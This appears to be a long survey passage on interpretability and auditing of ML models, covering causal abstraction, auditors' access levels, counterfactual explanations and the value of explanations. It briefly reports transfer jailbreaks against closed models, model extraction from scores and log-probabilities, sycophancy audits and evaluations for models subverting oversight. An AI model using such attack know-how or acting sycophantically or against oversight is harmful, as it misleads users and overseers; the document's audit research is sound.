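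Shah and colleagues say that removing components is probably not the most effective way to edit a model. Other methods retrain some of the weights or make a rank-one update, which replaces a weight matrix $W$ with $W + uv^\top$. This adds $u(v^\top k)$ to the matrix's output for an incoming vector $k$. The output stays the same if $k$ is perpendicular to $v$, so an editor can aim the update at particular inputs.

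### Causal abstraction

Ablation can show that a component matters without showing what it computes. Wang and colleagues explained GPT-2 small's behaviour with a short algorithm for finding the name that isn't repeated. Causal abstraction is a theory of when such an algorithm counts as a description of a network. Atticus Geiger and colleagues develop it for neural networks in *Causal Abstraction* (2023).

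A network implements an algorithm only if the two give the same outputs and interventions on the algorithm's variables have the same results as matching interventions on the network. The second condition is needed because many algorithms can give the same outputs. The usual test is an interchange intervention, which replaces a variable's value with the one it takes on another input. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) notes that activation patching can be used to intervene on the network in this test.

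One hypothesis about a network that adds three numbers is that it adds the first two, then adds the third. Under this hypothesis, the intermediate sum is 3 for the input (1, 2, 3) and 9 for (4, 5, 7). Using 9 as the intermediate sum in the first calculation gives 9 + 3 = 12. To test the hypothesis, researchers run the network on both inputs and copy the activations that supposedly hold the intermediate sum from the second run into the first. If the hypothesis is right, the network also outputs 12. If those activations actually hold the sum of the last two numbers, it outputs 1 + 12 = 13.

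In practice the match is rarely perfect. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), which applies the approach to the language model Alpaca, uses a graded measure called interchange intervention accuracy. If $g$ is the algorithm, $v$ its variable and $m$ the matching part of the network, this is the share of input pairs $(x, x')$ for which

$$f_{m \leftarrow m(x')}(x) = g_{v \leftarrow v(x')}(x).$$

A variable may also be spread over many neurons. Distributed alignment search looks for it by learning a rotation of the activations, as *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) describes. For example, if a network stores a value as the sum of two neurons' activations, a rotation can line up one new axis with that sum. Researchers then swap the value along that axis and rotate back.

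### Several explanations for one network

Méloux and colleagues asked whether these tests single out one explanation. They trained tiny networks on logic tasks so that they could check every possibility. One network, with two hidden layers of three neurons, computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. An algorithm for XOR might check that at least one input is 1 and that not both are. Another might check whether only the first input is 1 or only the second is.

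In this network they found 85 different circuits that computed XOR perfectly on their own. On average, each circuit's neurons could be consistently interpreted as logic gates in 536 ways. They also looked for places where the network might implement either of two candidate algorithms, and found 159 with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

The problem was worse in larger networks. Increasing the size of the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect placements from 8 to 3,700. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number of explanations but still left more than one. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that reproduced those layers' behaviour.

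Some of this multiplicity seems harmless. If one layer computes a value and the next passes it on, both layers contain the value. Two different algorithms can also both pass the test perfectly, which is more worrying because they describe the intermediate steps differently.

Méloux and colleagues consider several replies. One is that an explanation only has to help people predict or control the model, so having several is no problem. Physicists, for example, use two formulations of classical mechanics that are based on different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. Another reply is to prefer the smallest circuit, but they doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject an explanation, and in their experiments choosing by size did not leave a single explanation. They are more hopeful about stricter tests that also account for the parts of the network an explanation leaves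 out. Another reply is that large models trained on many tasks may have fewer valid explanations. They accept that this is possible but say that someone needs to demonstrate it.

### Alignment maps that are too flexible

A rotation is a fairly simple way to match activations to an algorithm's variables, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require the alignment map to be simple. Sutter, Minder and colleagues prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) that if the alignment map can be any reversible function, then under fairly weak assumptions any network matches any algorithm.

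The main assumptions are that different inputs produce different activations and that some activation can produce each possible output. A sufficiently flexible map can then work like a lookup table. It identifies both inputs from their activations, works out what the algorithm would output after the swap, and supplies an activation that makes the network give that output. The network therefore passes the test even though the map has carried out the algorithm.

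Sutter and colleagues showed that this happens in practice. With flexible maps, untrained language models reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on the task of finding the indirect object. Flexible maps could also match the smallest trained Pythia models to the algorithm, although those models can't do the task.

Unrestricted maps can find mechanisms that aren't there. Allowing only linear maps, such as rotations, avoids this problem but assumes that networks store information linearly, so it may miss real mechanisms. Sutter and colleagues call this a dilemma. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) offers some support for the linearity assumption, reporting no known case of a pretrained large language model that represents a causal variable non-linearly. However, it also describes small recurrent networks that do.

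Their own results suggest a partial solution. As the Pythia models trained, simpler maps became sufficient for a perfect match, so a map's complexity does carry information about the network. Researchers could report the accuracy of maps of increasing complexity on both the trained network and an untrained copy. If a simple map worked well on the trained network and poorly on the untrained one, the match would be much better evidence that training had produced the algorithm.

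## What each level of access makes answerable

An investigator's access level is what they can use to study a model, and it limits which counterfactual queries they can answer, however much work they do. A refused loan applicant has one decision. An outside auditor may be able to send the model thousands of inputs without seeing its weights. Researchers can patch an activation only if they have the network.

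### Five access levels

1. Outputs only: the investigator chooses inputs and sees what the model returns, which may be a bare decision or a score.
2. Outputs and representative data: they also have a sample of the inputs that the model receives in practice.
3. Internals: they can read and change weights and activations, and compute gradients.
4. The means to retrain: they have the training data, the code and enough computing power to run the training again.
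5. Causal knowledge of the world: they know how an action, such as taking a better-paid job, would change a person's features.

A company can grant the first four. It usually can't grant the fifth, because neither its model nor its data contain that knowledge.

Auditors have names for some of these levels. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) uses "black-box" for access to outputs only, "grey-box" for partial access to the internals and "white-box" for full access to them. "Outside-the-box" access covers material such as code, documentation and training data, which an auditor might get without the weights. The levels above are therefore not always cumulative, but the table assumes that each includes the ones before it. A pass is one run of the model on one input, and the larger counts are rough.

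| What changes | Outputs only | Plus data sample | Plus internals | Plus means to retrain | Plus causal knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An input feature, to a stated value | Exact, 1 pass | Exact, 1 pass | Exact, 1 pass | Exact, 1 pass | Exact, 1 pass |
| An input feature, to random people's values | Unanswerable | Approximate, 100 passes | Approximate, 100 passes | Exact for the training data, 1 pass per record | Exact for the training data, 1 pass per record |
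| The input, by the least that alters the decision | Approximate, thousands of passes | Approximate, thousands of passes | Approximate, hundreds of passes | Approximate, hundreds of passes | Approximate, hundreds of passes |
| A training example, deleted | Unanswerable | Unanswerable | Unanswerable | Exact, 1 retraining | Exact, 1 retraining |
| The model type | Unanswerable | Unanswerable | Unanswerable | Exact, 1 retraining | Exact, 1 retraining |
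| A value inside the model | Unanswerable | Unanswerable | Exact, 1 or 2 passes | Exact, 1 or 2 passes | Exact, 1 or 2 passes |
| A person's circumstances, through an action | Unanswerable | Unanswerable | Unanswerable | Unanswerable | Approximate, 1 pass per simulated outcome |

Retraining once gives an exact answer for only one set of random choices, so a question about the average over random seeds requires many retrainings. An investigator who has the training data but little computing power can still use an influence function to estimate the effect of deleting training examples.

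Finding the smallest input change can require data as well as the model's outputs. Artelt and Hammer (2019), in *On the computation of counterfactual explanations*, point out that Wachter and colleagues' distance measure needs data because it divides the change in each feature by that feature's typical variation. Suppose an applicant needs 6 more points on a score that counts each unit of income once and each unit of savings twice. They could raise their income by 6 or their savings by 3. If income typically varies by 10 and savings by 3, the distances are 6/10 = 0.6 and 3/3 = 1, so the income change counts as smaller. An investigator without data would have to treat all units alike and would recommend the savings change.

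Access to a model's internals mainly saves work in finding the smallest change to an input that alters the output. If the model is linear and its weights are known, this search is a linear programme, which standard software solves quickly and exactly. A method with access only to outputs may have to sample inputs around the original, which becomes difficult when there are many features.

### Identical outputs, different answers

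To prove that a query is unanswerable, it is enough to find two cases that look the same to the investigator but have different answers. Let $P$ be a pipeline together with the world around it, $V(P)$ everything that an access level lets someone observe about it, and $Q(P)$ the true answer to a query. The access level can settle the query only if

$$V(P) = V(P') \;\Rightarrow\; Q(P) = Q(P') \quad \text{for all } P, P'.$$

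Suppose a second lender is identical to the first, except that it stores the record at 33 twice by mistake. For every possible income, the nearest record has the same outcome for both lenders, so their models make the same decisions. But deleting one copy of the second lender's record does not change the refusal of the applicant earning 35, because the other copy remains. The leave-one-out effect is therefore 0 for the second lender, compared with 1 for the first. An auditor who tried every income would get identical decisions from both lenders, so no rule for calculating the effect from those decisions could be right about both.

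The extra copy also changes the answer about the model type. With three voters, the original lender would approve the applicant, but the careless lender would reject them. The careless lender's three nearest records are 33, 33 and 40, so two defaulters outvote one borrower who repaid.

Access to the internals would expose the mistake here, because a nearest-neighbour model stores its training records. If the lender instead trains a decision tree with one test, the tree contains only the threshold 36.5, whether the training data had one copy of the record at 33 or two. Deleting one copy and retraining moves the threshold to 30 in the first case and leaves it at 36.5 in the second. Two identical trees can therefore differ after the same deletion and retraining.

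Two networks can give the same output for every input but respond differently when a researcher changes their internal values. Suppose both networks add three numbers, but one starts by adding the first two and the other starts by adding the last two. If the researcher sets the intermediate sum to zero on the input (1, 2, 3), the first network outputs 3 and the second outputs 1.

Even complete access to the pipeline isn't enough to answer queries about actions in the world. In the earlier example of a score that adds income and savings, a rise of 4 in income was sufficient because earning more led the applicant to save more. But if income and savings go together in the data only because family wealth raises both, raising income doesn't change savings, so income has to rise by the full 6. The data, code and model could be the same in both cases, so we couldn't tell from them which case applies.

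These proofs rule out only methods that work for every pipeline, so an investigator who can justify an extra assumption may learn more. For example, an auditor who knew that the lender had removed duplicates could exclude the careless lender, although other datasets might still produce the same decisions.

### Surrogates, proxies and estimated gradients

Investigators with limited access often train a surrogate, a model that imitates the original's outputs and is usually simple enough for a person to read. Suppose an auditor queries the lender's model at incomes of 20, 33, 40, 48 and 60 and fits a threshold. Thresholds of 34 and 39 both reproduce all five decisions, but only the lower one approves the applicant earning 35. More queries would settle this, but they would not reveal anything about duplicate records, because the surrogate learns only from outputs.

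A surrogate can also match the original's predictions for different reasons, as the tree-based models and logistic regressions in Thackshanaramana's comparison often did. Sokol and Flach (2021), in *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, warn that explanation methods designed to work with any model can explain a particular model incorrectly.

A proxy is a separate model that resembles the original, such as one the investigator trains on similar data. The investigator can open and retrain the proxy, so they can answer every query about its pipeline exactly, but those answers may not carry over well to the original. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, deleting parts of a prompt often had different effects on different language models, especially when the parts were single words.

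Proxies are more useful when one query to the original model can check the result. According to Casper and colleagues, several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from optimising a prompt against an open model and then trying it on the closed one. The attacker finds out immediately whether the prompt works. However, an auditor who sees only outputs cannot check a proxy's prediction that deleting a certain document from the training data would change an answer.

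If the model returns a score, an investigator can also estimate its gradient by moving each feature a little in both directions:

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} \approx \frac{f(x + h e_i) - f(x - h e_i)}{2h},$$

where $h$ is the size of the step and $e_i$ changes only feature $i$. This takes 20 passes for ten features. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so it takes 301,056 passes, while someone with the internals gets the whole gradient from one forward and one backward pass.

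The accuracy of the estimated gradient depends on the step size $h$ and on how the service reports scores. If it rounds them to two decimals, each score can be off by up to 0.005 and the estimated gradient by up to $0.005/h$, which is 0.5 for a step of 0.01. A larger step reduces this error but measures the average slope over a wider range. If the service returns only decisions, the estimate will usually be zero. The method gives gradients only with respect to the inputs, so it can't supply the gradients that influence functions and attribution patching need.

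### A language model's account of itself

An investigator can also ask a language model why it gave an answer, or what it would have answered in another case. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether these self-explanations help an observer predict the model's behaviour. The cases came from seven datasets, including descriptions of patients, employees and moral dilemmas. Each of 18 models, from families such as GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, gave a yes/no judgement on a case and explained it. Five other language models then predicted the original model's judgement on a second case from the same dataset, which differed from the first in at most two features. They made each prediction twice, once with the explanation and once without.

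If the predictors' accuracy is $a_0$ without the explanation and $a_1$ with it, the score is

$$\text{NSG} = \frac{a_1 - a_0}{1 - a_0},$$

which stands for normalized simulatability gain. For instance, a rise from 75% to 82% gives 0.07/0.25 = 28%, so the explanation has removed 28% of the errors.

The explanations raised accuracy for every model, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, and the scores ranged from 11% to 36.5%. Averaged over models, the scores were lowest for moral dilemmas, at 6%, and highest for diabetes, at 42.8%. Some of the remaining errors were unavoidable because models don't always give the same answer to the same question. For Qwen3-32B, which scored 35.6%, even a predictor that knew the model's most likely answer to every question would have scored only 77.8%.

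Some explanations made predictions worse. In 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. For example, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and swerving into four women. It let the car continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures, but it swerved when the men and women changed places.

Mayne and colleagues also replaced each model's explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The original explanations scored 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points higher, even when the other models were stronger. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that models have privileged knowledge of themselves. The advantage seems real but small, since in every family the replacement explanations provided about nine-tenths of the benefit. Most of the benefit apparently comes from having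 a plausible reason for the answer, which another capable model can also supply.

Asking a model to find its own decision boundary is less promising. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) reports a trade-off between validity and minimality in the changed inputs that models propose as counterfactual explanations of their own answers. In the loan case, "an income of 200 would have been approved" is valid but hardly informative. An income of 36 is closer to the original, but the loan would still have been refused. Models didn't spontaneously try to predict their own response to the changed input, and prompting them to do so didn't help significantly.

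The two results are compatible, because a model can roughly describe what influences its answer without being able to predict where that answer changes. An investigator can check any proposed input with one query, so a self-explanation is a reasonable source of hypotheses about inputs. It is riskier as evidence about training or internal mechanisms, because outputs can't confirm it. Mayne and colleagues leave open whether their results would hold for a model that was trying to hide its reasoning.

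### Whether auditors need more than outputs

Casper and colleagues argue that an auditor with only outputs can't conduct a rigorous audit. Queries can show that a failure exists, but no finite number of them can rule one out without further assumptions. An auditor who has tested a thousand inputs doesn't know what the model does with the next one. (The random tests that Bilodeau and colleagues describe, for example, assume a limit on how fast the output can change.)

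Their example is sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. An auditor who sees only outputs can argue that a model doesn't adapt its answers to a user's politics by collecting examples in which it doesn't. An auditor who can also see the internals could train a classifier to guess the user's politics from the activations. If no classifier could do it, the model would have nothing to adapt to. That would be much stronger evidence, although in practice an auditor can show only that the classifiers they tried failed.

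They give further reasons for wanting more access:

- A developer who knows the tests can adjust the model's outputs on them and leave the underlying flaw in place.
- Outputs don't show whether the model itself refused a request or a separate filter blocked it.
- Fine-tuning on a few examples can bring back harmful abilities that earlier training had only suppressed.
- Training data can reveal the source of a problem. Audits of widely used datasets have found hateful material and child-abuse content that others had missed.

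*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an audit should have at least black-box access, which means being able to query the system and see its outputs. According to the paper, this access provides concrete evidence about the specific system, shows how it would behave in practice, works for any type of model, and carries less risk than stronger access.

These positions suit different queries, so they conflict less than they seem to. Running the model once is enough to determine exactly whether it would have approved the same applicant with a different recorded sex, and access to the weights adds nothing. Casper and colleagues say that many black-box counterfactual techniques mislead because they don't reliably identify causal relationships between features and outputs. That is a fair criticism of many attribution scores, but not of changing one input value and running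 the model again. Their case is much stronger for claims that a model never does something, and for questions about its training or mechanisms.

### What the answers give away

One reason for developers to limit access is that answers can leak the model or its data. If a linear model with ten features returns its score, 11 queries are enough to copy it. Setting every feature to zero gives the constant. Setting one feature to 1 and the rest to zero gives the constant plus that feature's weight, so repeating this for each feature gives all ten weights.

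The lender's explanations would leak personal data. If the lender cites the record at 33 as the reason for the refusal, it discloses that a borrower with that income defaulted. Anyone who also knows the model type and that approvals start at 36.5 can work out the income in the record on the other side of that threshold, since 2 × 36.5 − 33 = 40.

Language models can leak in a similar way. At the last step, a fixed matrix turns a list of internal numbers into a score for every possible next token. If the list has 4,000 numbers and the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, the scores can vary in only about 4,000 independent directions, no matter how many prompts are tried, so counting the directions reveals the length of the list. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, cite work that used a model's log-probabilities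 to recover details of its size and architecture. They also mention that evaluators who work for several companies might carry knowledge from one to another, and that supervising them takes staff time.

Both papers consider these risks manageable. A developer can let auditors run their own analyses through an interface that never releases the weights, or have them work in a secure room on its premises. Casper and colleagues note that such an interface could still leak the weights, because the products of weights and activations may be enough to reconstruct them. They also say employees may be a greater risk than auditors, since AI companies regularly recruit from one another.

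### What outside evaluators could see in 2026

At the start of 2026, outside evaluators of the most advanced models could usually only query them, and had only days to do so. Charnock and colleagues mention that Apollo Research, a group that tests models for scheming, and the UK's AI Security Institute each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't specify what that means. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that developers still decide what access to give.

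Access for some groups then increased. In February and March, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, study their most capable internal models. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, this included the models' raw chains of thought, the text in which they reason before answering. But in September, ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reported that Anthropic had not given the UK institute Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, although similar US bodies had received it.

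In October, Anthropic began giving METR what Anthropic calls employee-like access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, so it lets evaluators see more and report their conclusions. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have Anthropic hardware and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto findings. METR still can't access customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Withholding the architecture seems to restrict queries about mechanisms, since a researcher has to know what components exist before choosing one to change.

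OpenAI followed in November with embedded assessors from Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's list of what the assessors may receive, which includes model checkpoints, source code, and training and evaluation data. Goodfire will analyse models' internals during training. Transluce has six weeks to examine OpenAI's alignment evaluations, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months on questions such as whether training gave models an incentive to subvert oversight.

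With checkpoints, someone can partly answer that question by comparing the model before and after a stage of training, which shows what changed during the stage. To learn which part of the training data caused the change, they would have to repeat the stage without that part, or estimate the result of doing so.

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that evaluators would get employee-like access, and critics say the programme falls short of this. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI often approves the teams' members and chooses which staff they may speak to. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, points out that no assessor can read the company's internal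 Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, that it expects to work more closely with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to other employees.

Assessors also can't always publish what they learn. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo's account of its terms with OpenAI. Apollo can't publish something it learned from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

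## How the target and purpose of an explanation select the question

An investigator with every level of access could answer all four questions about the applicant earning 35, but would still have to choose which answer to give. The choice depends on the explanation target (what needs explaining) and the explanation purpose (what the recipient wants to do with the explanation).

To show how purposes can conflict, suppose the loan applicant is 23, and the lender adds 2 to the income of anyone aged 25 or over before looking for the nearest record. This applicant gets no addition, so the earlier results still hold. But being 25 would now also have reversed the refusal, because an income of 35 would have counted as 37.

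### Four targets

"Why did the lender refuse?" can be a question about four different things.

| Target | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| A single decision | Why did the model refuse this applicant? | It would have approved an income above 36.5, or the same income at the age of 25 |
| The model's general behaviour | How does the model treat applicants? | It approves incomes above 36.5, or above 34.5 from the age of 25 |
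| The training process | Why does the model draw the line there? | One borrower defaulted at 33, another repaid at 40, and the lender uses only the nearest record |
| The phenomenon in the world | Does a higher income make people more likely to repay? | The model alone can't settle this |

Freiesleben (2022) argues in *What Does Explainable AI Explain?* that mistaking the target is worse than giving a poor explanation, because a good explanation of one target may not explain another at all. The record at 33 explains where the model's decision boundary lies, but not why people on low incomes default.

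Researchers classify the targets of explanation in different ways. In *Position: Explainable AI is Causality in Disguise*, Karimi (2026) sorts questions by whether they concern the data, the model or a decision, and argues that answering any of them requires a causal model. Data questions are about how the data are distributed and what produced them; his example is "Why are most successful applicants male?" Model questions are about how inputs become outputs and how the internal mechanisms work. Decision questions are about why the model gave a particular output and when it would have given another; his example is "How can I change my loan rejection?"

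Freiesleben instead asks whether an explanation is about the model or the phenomenon, and whether it describes an association or a cause. He illustrates the four combinations with users of a stroke-prediction model.

| Level | Question about the loan | Who would ask it about strokes |
|---|---|---|
| Model, association | How do predictions vary with income? | A doctor who disagrees with a prediction and wants to know what the model focused on |
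| Model, cause | How would changing the recorded income change the prediction? | An insurer that wants a model people can't game |
| Phenomenon, association | Do people with higher incomes repay more often? | A scientist looking for unknown predictors of stroke |
| Phenomenon, cause | Would earning more make this applicant more likely to repay? | A patient who wants to lower their risk |

The two schemes disagree about recourse. Karimi treats the applicant's request for a way to reverse the refusal as a question about a decision. Freiesleben puts recourse in the last row because he thinks advice should make people more likely to repay, rather than help them game the model. Karimi's placement fits what the applicant literally asks, but Freiesleben's suits the stroke patient better, because the patient wants a lower chance of having a stroke, not just a lower predicted risk.

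Neither scheme has an obvious place for the training process. Karimi's data questions are about where the data came from, not how each record affected the model, and Freiesleben's model questions are about a model that has already been trained. An explanation that cites the record at 33 therefore fits neither scheme.

### Contesting the refusal and getting the loan

To contest the refusal, the applicant needs evidence that the lender did something wrong. The query should therefore change only something that the lender had no right to use or recorded incorrectly. For example, the model would have approved the same application from someone aged 25, so the applicant has a case if the law forbids lenders to treat young adults differently. If the lender had recorded the applicant's income as 35 when it was 38, the useful query would correct that figure.

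An applicant who wants a loan needs to know which changes are within their power, such as raising their income, so age is no longer relevant. The query also has to be about an action, such as taking a better-paid job, because the action may change other features and the lender may retrain its model before the applicant completes it.

In *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!*, Freiesleben and König (2023) use this conflict over age to argue that no single explanation technique can serve every purpose. Wachter and colleagues had presented counterfactual explanations as helping people understand decisions, contest them and obtain better ones. Freiesleben and König reply that age belongs in an explanation meant for contesting a decision but not in one meant for recourse, since nobody can become younger. They also doubt that counterfactual explanations suit the vaguer purpose of understanding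 a model, because each one reveals little about it.

(This applicant could wait two years, but that is poor advice for someone who needs the money now.)

A lender could give both explanations, but an actionability constraint removes age before the search begins, so the software never finds the explanation that would support a complaint. The applicant correctly learns that an extra 1.5 thousand of income would bring them to the decision threshold, and has no reason to suspect that age played any part.

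### Finding a fault, and auditing for discrimination

Developers debugging a model often don't know at first which target to study. An input change that reverses a decision isn't by itself evidence of a fault. Freiesleben distinguishes counterfactual explanations, which describe the model, from adversarial examples, which are errors. To call an output an error, someone has to compare it with the truth. If people earning 35 usually repay, the refusal is a mistake, and the developers can look for its source.

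Suppose the developers suspect the data, and the borrower earning 33 actually repaid but a clerk entered the wrong outcome. Deleting or correcting the record would turn the refusal into an approval, but only the correction shows what the model should have been. Deletion moves the line between refusal and approval to 30, while correction moves it to 26.5, halfway between 20 and 33, so an applicant earning 28 would get the loan from the corrected model but not from the one with the record deleted. If the record is right but the program retrieves the wrong one, no change to the data will repair the fault, and the developers need to intervene on the retrieval step.

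The purpose also affects which inputs are worth testing. Freiesleben and König object to explanation methods that run a model on inputs unlike its training data, because equally accurate models can disagree on such inputs. They accept these tests for debugging and checking robustness. Drawing features independently can create impossible inputs, which are therefore more acceptable when the purpose is to find a bug.

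An auditor looking for discrimination is interested in the model's general behaviour. The applicant's refusal shows that age can decide a case, but not how often. To find out, the auditor can take every application from someone under 25, change the age to 25, keep everything else the same and count the decisions that change. These are the applicants who earn between 34.5 and 36.5. If 10 of 200 young applicants are in that range, the model refuses 5% of young applicants because of the age rule.

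Suppose the lender drops the rule and instead uses the length of an applicant's credit history, which is usually shorter for young people. Changing the recorded age now has no effect, because the model never receives it. The auditor has to compare the decisions for younger and older applicants, and then ask why they differ. That requires knowledge of how credit histories develop, so the target of the explanation is now the world rather than the model. A test that changes only the recorded age can prove direct discrimination, but it can't rule out discrimination through a proxy.

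### Paying for data, deleting it and choosing a model

A company that wants to pay people for their records can use Data Shapley to divide the payment. One refused loan is too little to base a payment on, so the company would add up each record's scores over many predictions.

A borrower who asks the lender to delete their record raises a different question, which is whether the system still contains their data. Deleting the record of the borrower at 60 would change no decision at any income, because the borrower at 48 also repaid. The borrower at 60 still has a reason to ask, because this model stores its training records and they want theirs removed. The lender can use the leave-one-out effect to work out what its decisions will be after the deletion, but the effect doesn't show whether the record is gone.

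Three voters would have approved this applicant, but that is a weak reason for a lender to choose three voters over one. The lender needs to know which model better predicts whether future applicants will repay. If we ignore the age rule, the two models disagree only about applicants with incomes between 34 and 36.5. None of the five past borrowers had an income in that range, so the records don't directly show whether such applicants repay. To find out, the lender would have to lend to some of them or get data from elsewhere.

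### Learning about the world

A researcher might use the lender's model to study what makes people repay. The model's threshold shows that, among five borrowers, those with higher incomes repaid. Freiesleben thinks explanation methods can support conclusions about associations like this if researchers measure the uncertainty. One such method is the partial dependence plot, for which researchers set a feature to the same value for everybody, average the model's predictions and repeat this for other values. He and his co-authors define the true plot as the one the real data-generating process would give. The error in a model's plot then comes from the bias of the learning process, its variance between training sets, and averaging over a limited sample.

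An association between income and repayment doesn't show that a pay rise would make an applicant more likely to repay, because family wealth might raise both.

### What people ask

The purposes above come from reasoning about what people need. In *Questioning the AI*, Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020) looked for evidence of what users of AI products ask. They listed the kinds of explanation that existing methods could produce and wrote typical questions for each, such as "why?", "why not?" and "what if?". They then interviewed 20 designers and user-experience practitioners at IBM for 45 to 60 minutes each. The participants went through the questions on cards, said which ones their users asked, and added others. The resulting set of questions is called the XAI Question Bank.

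The interviews yielded 170 user questions, 124 of which fitted the original categories. Questions about why the system gave a particular output came up for every product and often ranked at the top, usually because something had surprised a user. Participants mentioned only three counterfactual questions about what would happen if the input changed, and these did not rank high.

People may still find counterfactuals useful. Liao and colleagues count "why not?" questions separately, but someone who asks one usually wants to know what would have produced the expected result. One participant complained that LIME attributed an item's poor predicted sales to its boot cut without showing whether a skinny cut would sell better. Commercial products also rarely offered counterfactual explanations at the time, so people may not have thought to ask for them.

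Participants also described why users want explanations. For example, planners who use a supply-chain tool want to know why it predicts a delay because the reason determines what they do next. They can't change the weather, but they may be able to solve a smaller problem with a phone call. This evidence is indirect because the participants were designers at one company, not users. Most of their products supported people at work, so someone who has just been refused a loan by a model may well ask different questions.

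Shen and Huang (2021), in *Explaining the Road Not Taken*, compared the bank's 43 questions with 218 papers on explaining language-processing models, published between 2015 and 2020. About 44% of the papers highlighted parts of the input text. Shen and Huang linked 16 of the 43 questions to counterfactual inquiries, such as why the model predicted one label instead of another, but only three papers focused on counterfactual explanations.

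The gap was real, but 16 seems too high because it includes questions such as which data the system does not use. Only ten clearly ask why the system didn't do something else, or what would change its output. Many of the bank's questions also came from Liao and colleagues' review of methods, so their number doesn't show how often users ask them. The count of papers stops in 2020, when counterfactual explanations for text were only beginning to attract attention.

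### Valuing an explanation by the decision it improves

Researchers can test whether an explanation achieves its purpose. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) starts from a decision task with four parts: the available actions, the possible states of the world, how likely each state is, and a score for each action in each state. For a loan officer who reviews the model's decisions, the actions are to approve or refuse the loan, the state is whether the applicant would repay, and the score could be 1 for a right decision and 0 for a wrong one.

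Let $R_V$ be the best average score that an ideal decision-maker could achieve after seeing the information $V$:

$$R_V = \mathbb{E}_v\Big[\max_a \mathbb{E}[u(a, s) \mid V = v]\Big],$$

where $u(a, s)$ is the score for action $a$ in state $s$. Write $R_\varnothing$ for the best score without any information about the individual case, $X$ for everything known about the case and $A$ for the decisions people make without the explanation. Let $B_1$ and $B_0$ be people's actual average scores with and without it. The three quantities are:

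$$R_X - R_\varnothing \qquad \text{(theoretic value)}$$
$$R_X - R_A \qquad \text{(human-complementary value)}$$
$$B_1 - B_0 \qquad \text{(behavioural value)}$$

Suppose 60% of applicants would repay, so approving everybody scores 0.60. If the best possible use of the applications scores 0.80, the theoretic value is 0.20. Suppose also that an ideal decision-maker who saw only the officers' own choices could score 0.72. That leaves 0.08 for an explanation to help the officers obtain. If officers score 0.70 without the explanation and 0.73 with it, its behavioural value is 0.03, less than half of the 0.08 available.

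The theoretic value is the same for every explanation because it depends only on the task. Guo and colleagues consider this an advantage, since researchers can reject a task before they recruit anyone. If knowing more about each applicant hardly improves the best possible decision, no explanation will help much.

They also prove that an explanation computed from the input and the prediction adds nothing for an ideal decision-maker who already has both. Explanations help people because people don't extract all the information the input and prediction contain. But this result assumes that the decision-maker knows how inputs, predictions and outcomes are related. The applicant doesn't know the lender's model, so learning that an age of 25 would have reversed the refusal gives them new information for deciding whether to complain, however well they reason.

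Guo and colleagues applied the framework to two earlier experiments with people and to a simulated audit. The table shows behavioural values in percentage points of accuracy.

| Decision | Explanation | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Is this hotel review deceptive? | Words highlighted by LIME | +10 |
| | Similar reviews | +8 |
| | Words highlighted at random | +7 |
| Is this book review positive? | Four types | 0 to +1 |
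| Is this beer review positive? | Four types | −2 to 0 |
| Did the model's training data include toxic comments? (simulated) | The most important internal feature | 0 |
| | The five most important internal features | +4 |

The explanations of book and beer reviews contained almost no useful information that people's own judgements had missed. Guo and colleagues say that their framework would have predicted the disappointing results. People were poor at spotting deceptive reviews on their own, which left more room for improvement. Yet random highlighting produced most of the gain that LIME's highlights did, with overlapping margins of error. This suggests that much of the benefit didn't depend on what the highlights revealed about the model.

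In the audit, Guo and colleagues trained one model on data with toxic comments and another on data without them. The explanations listed features that a sparse autoencoder had found in the model's activations. Three features contained nearly all the useful information, but the decision-maker, a language model (Qwen3-14B) used in place of a person, gained only 2 points from them. The result is therefore weak evidence about human auditors.

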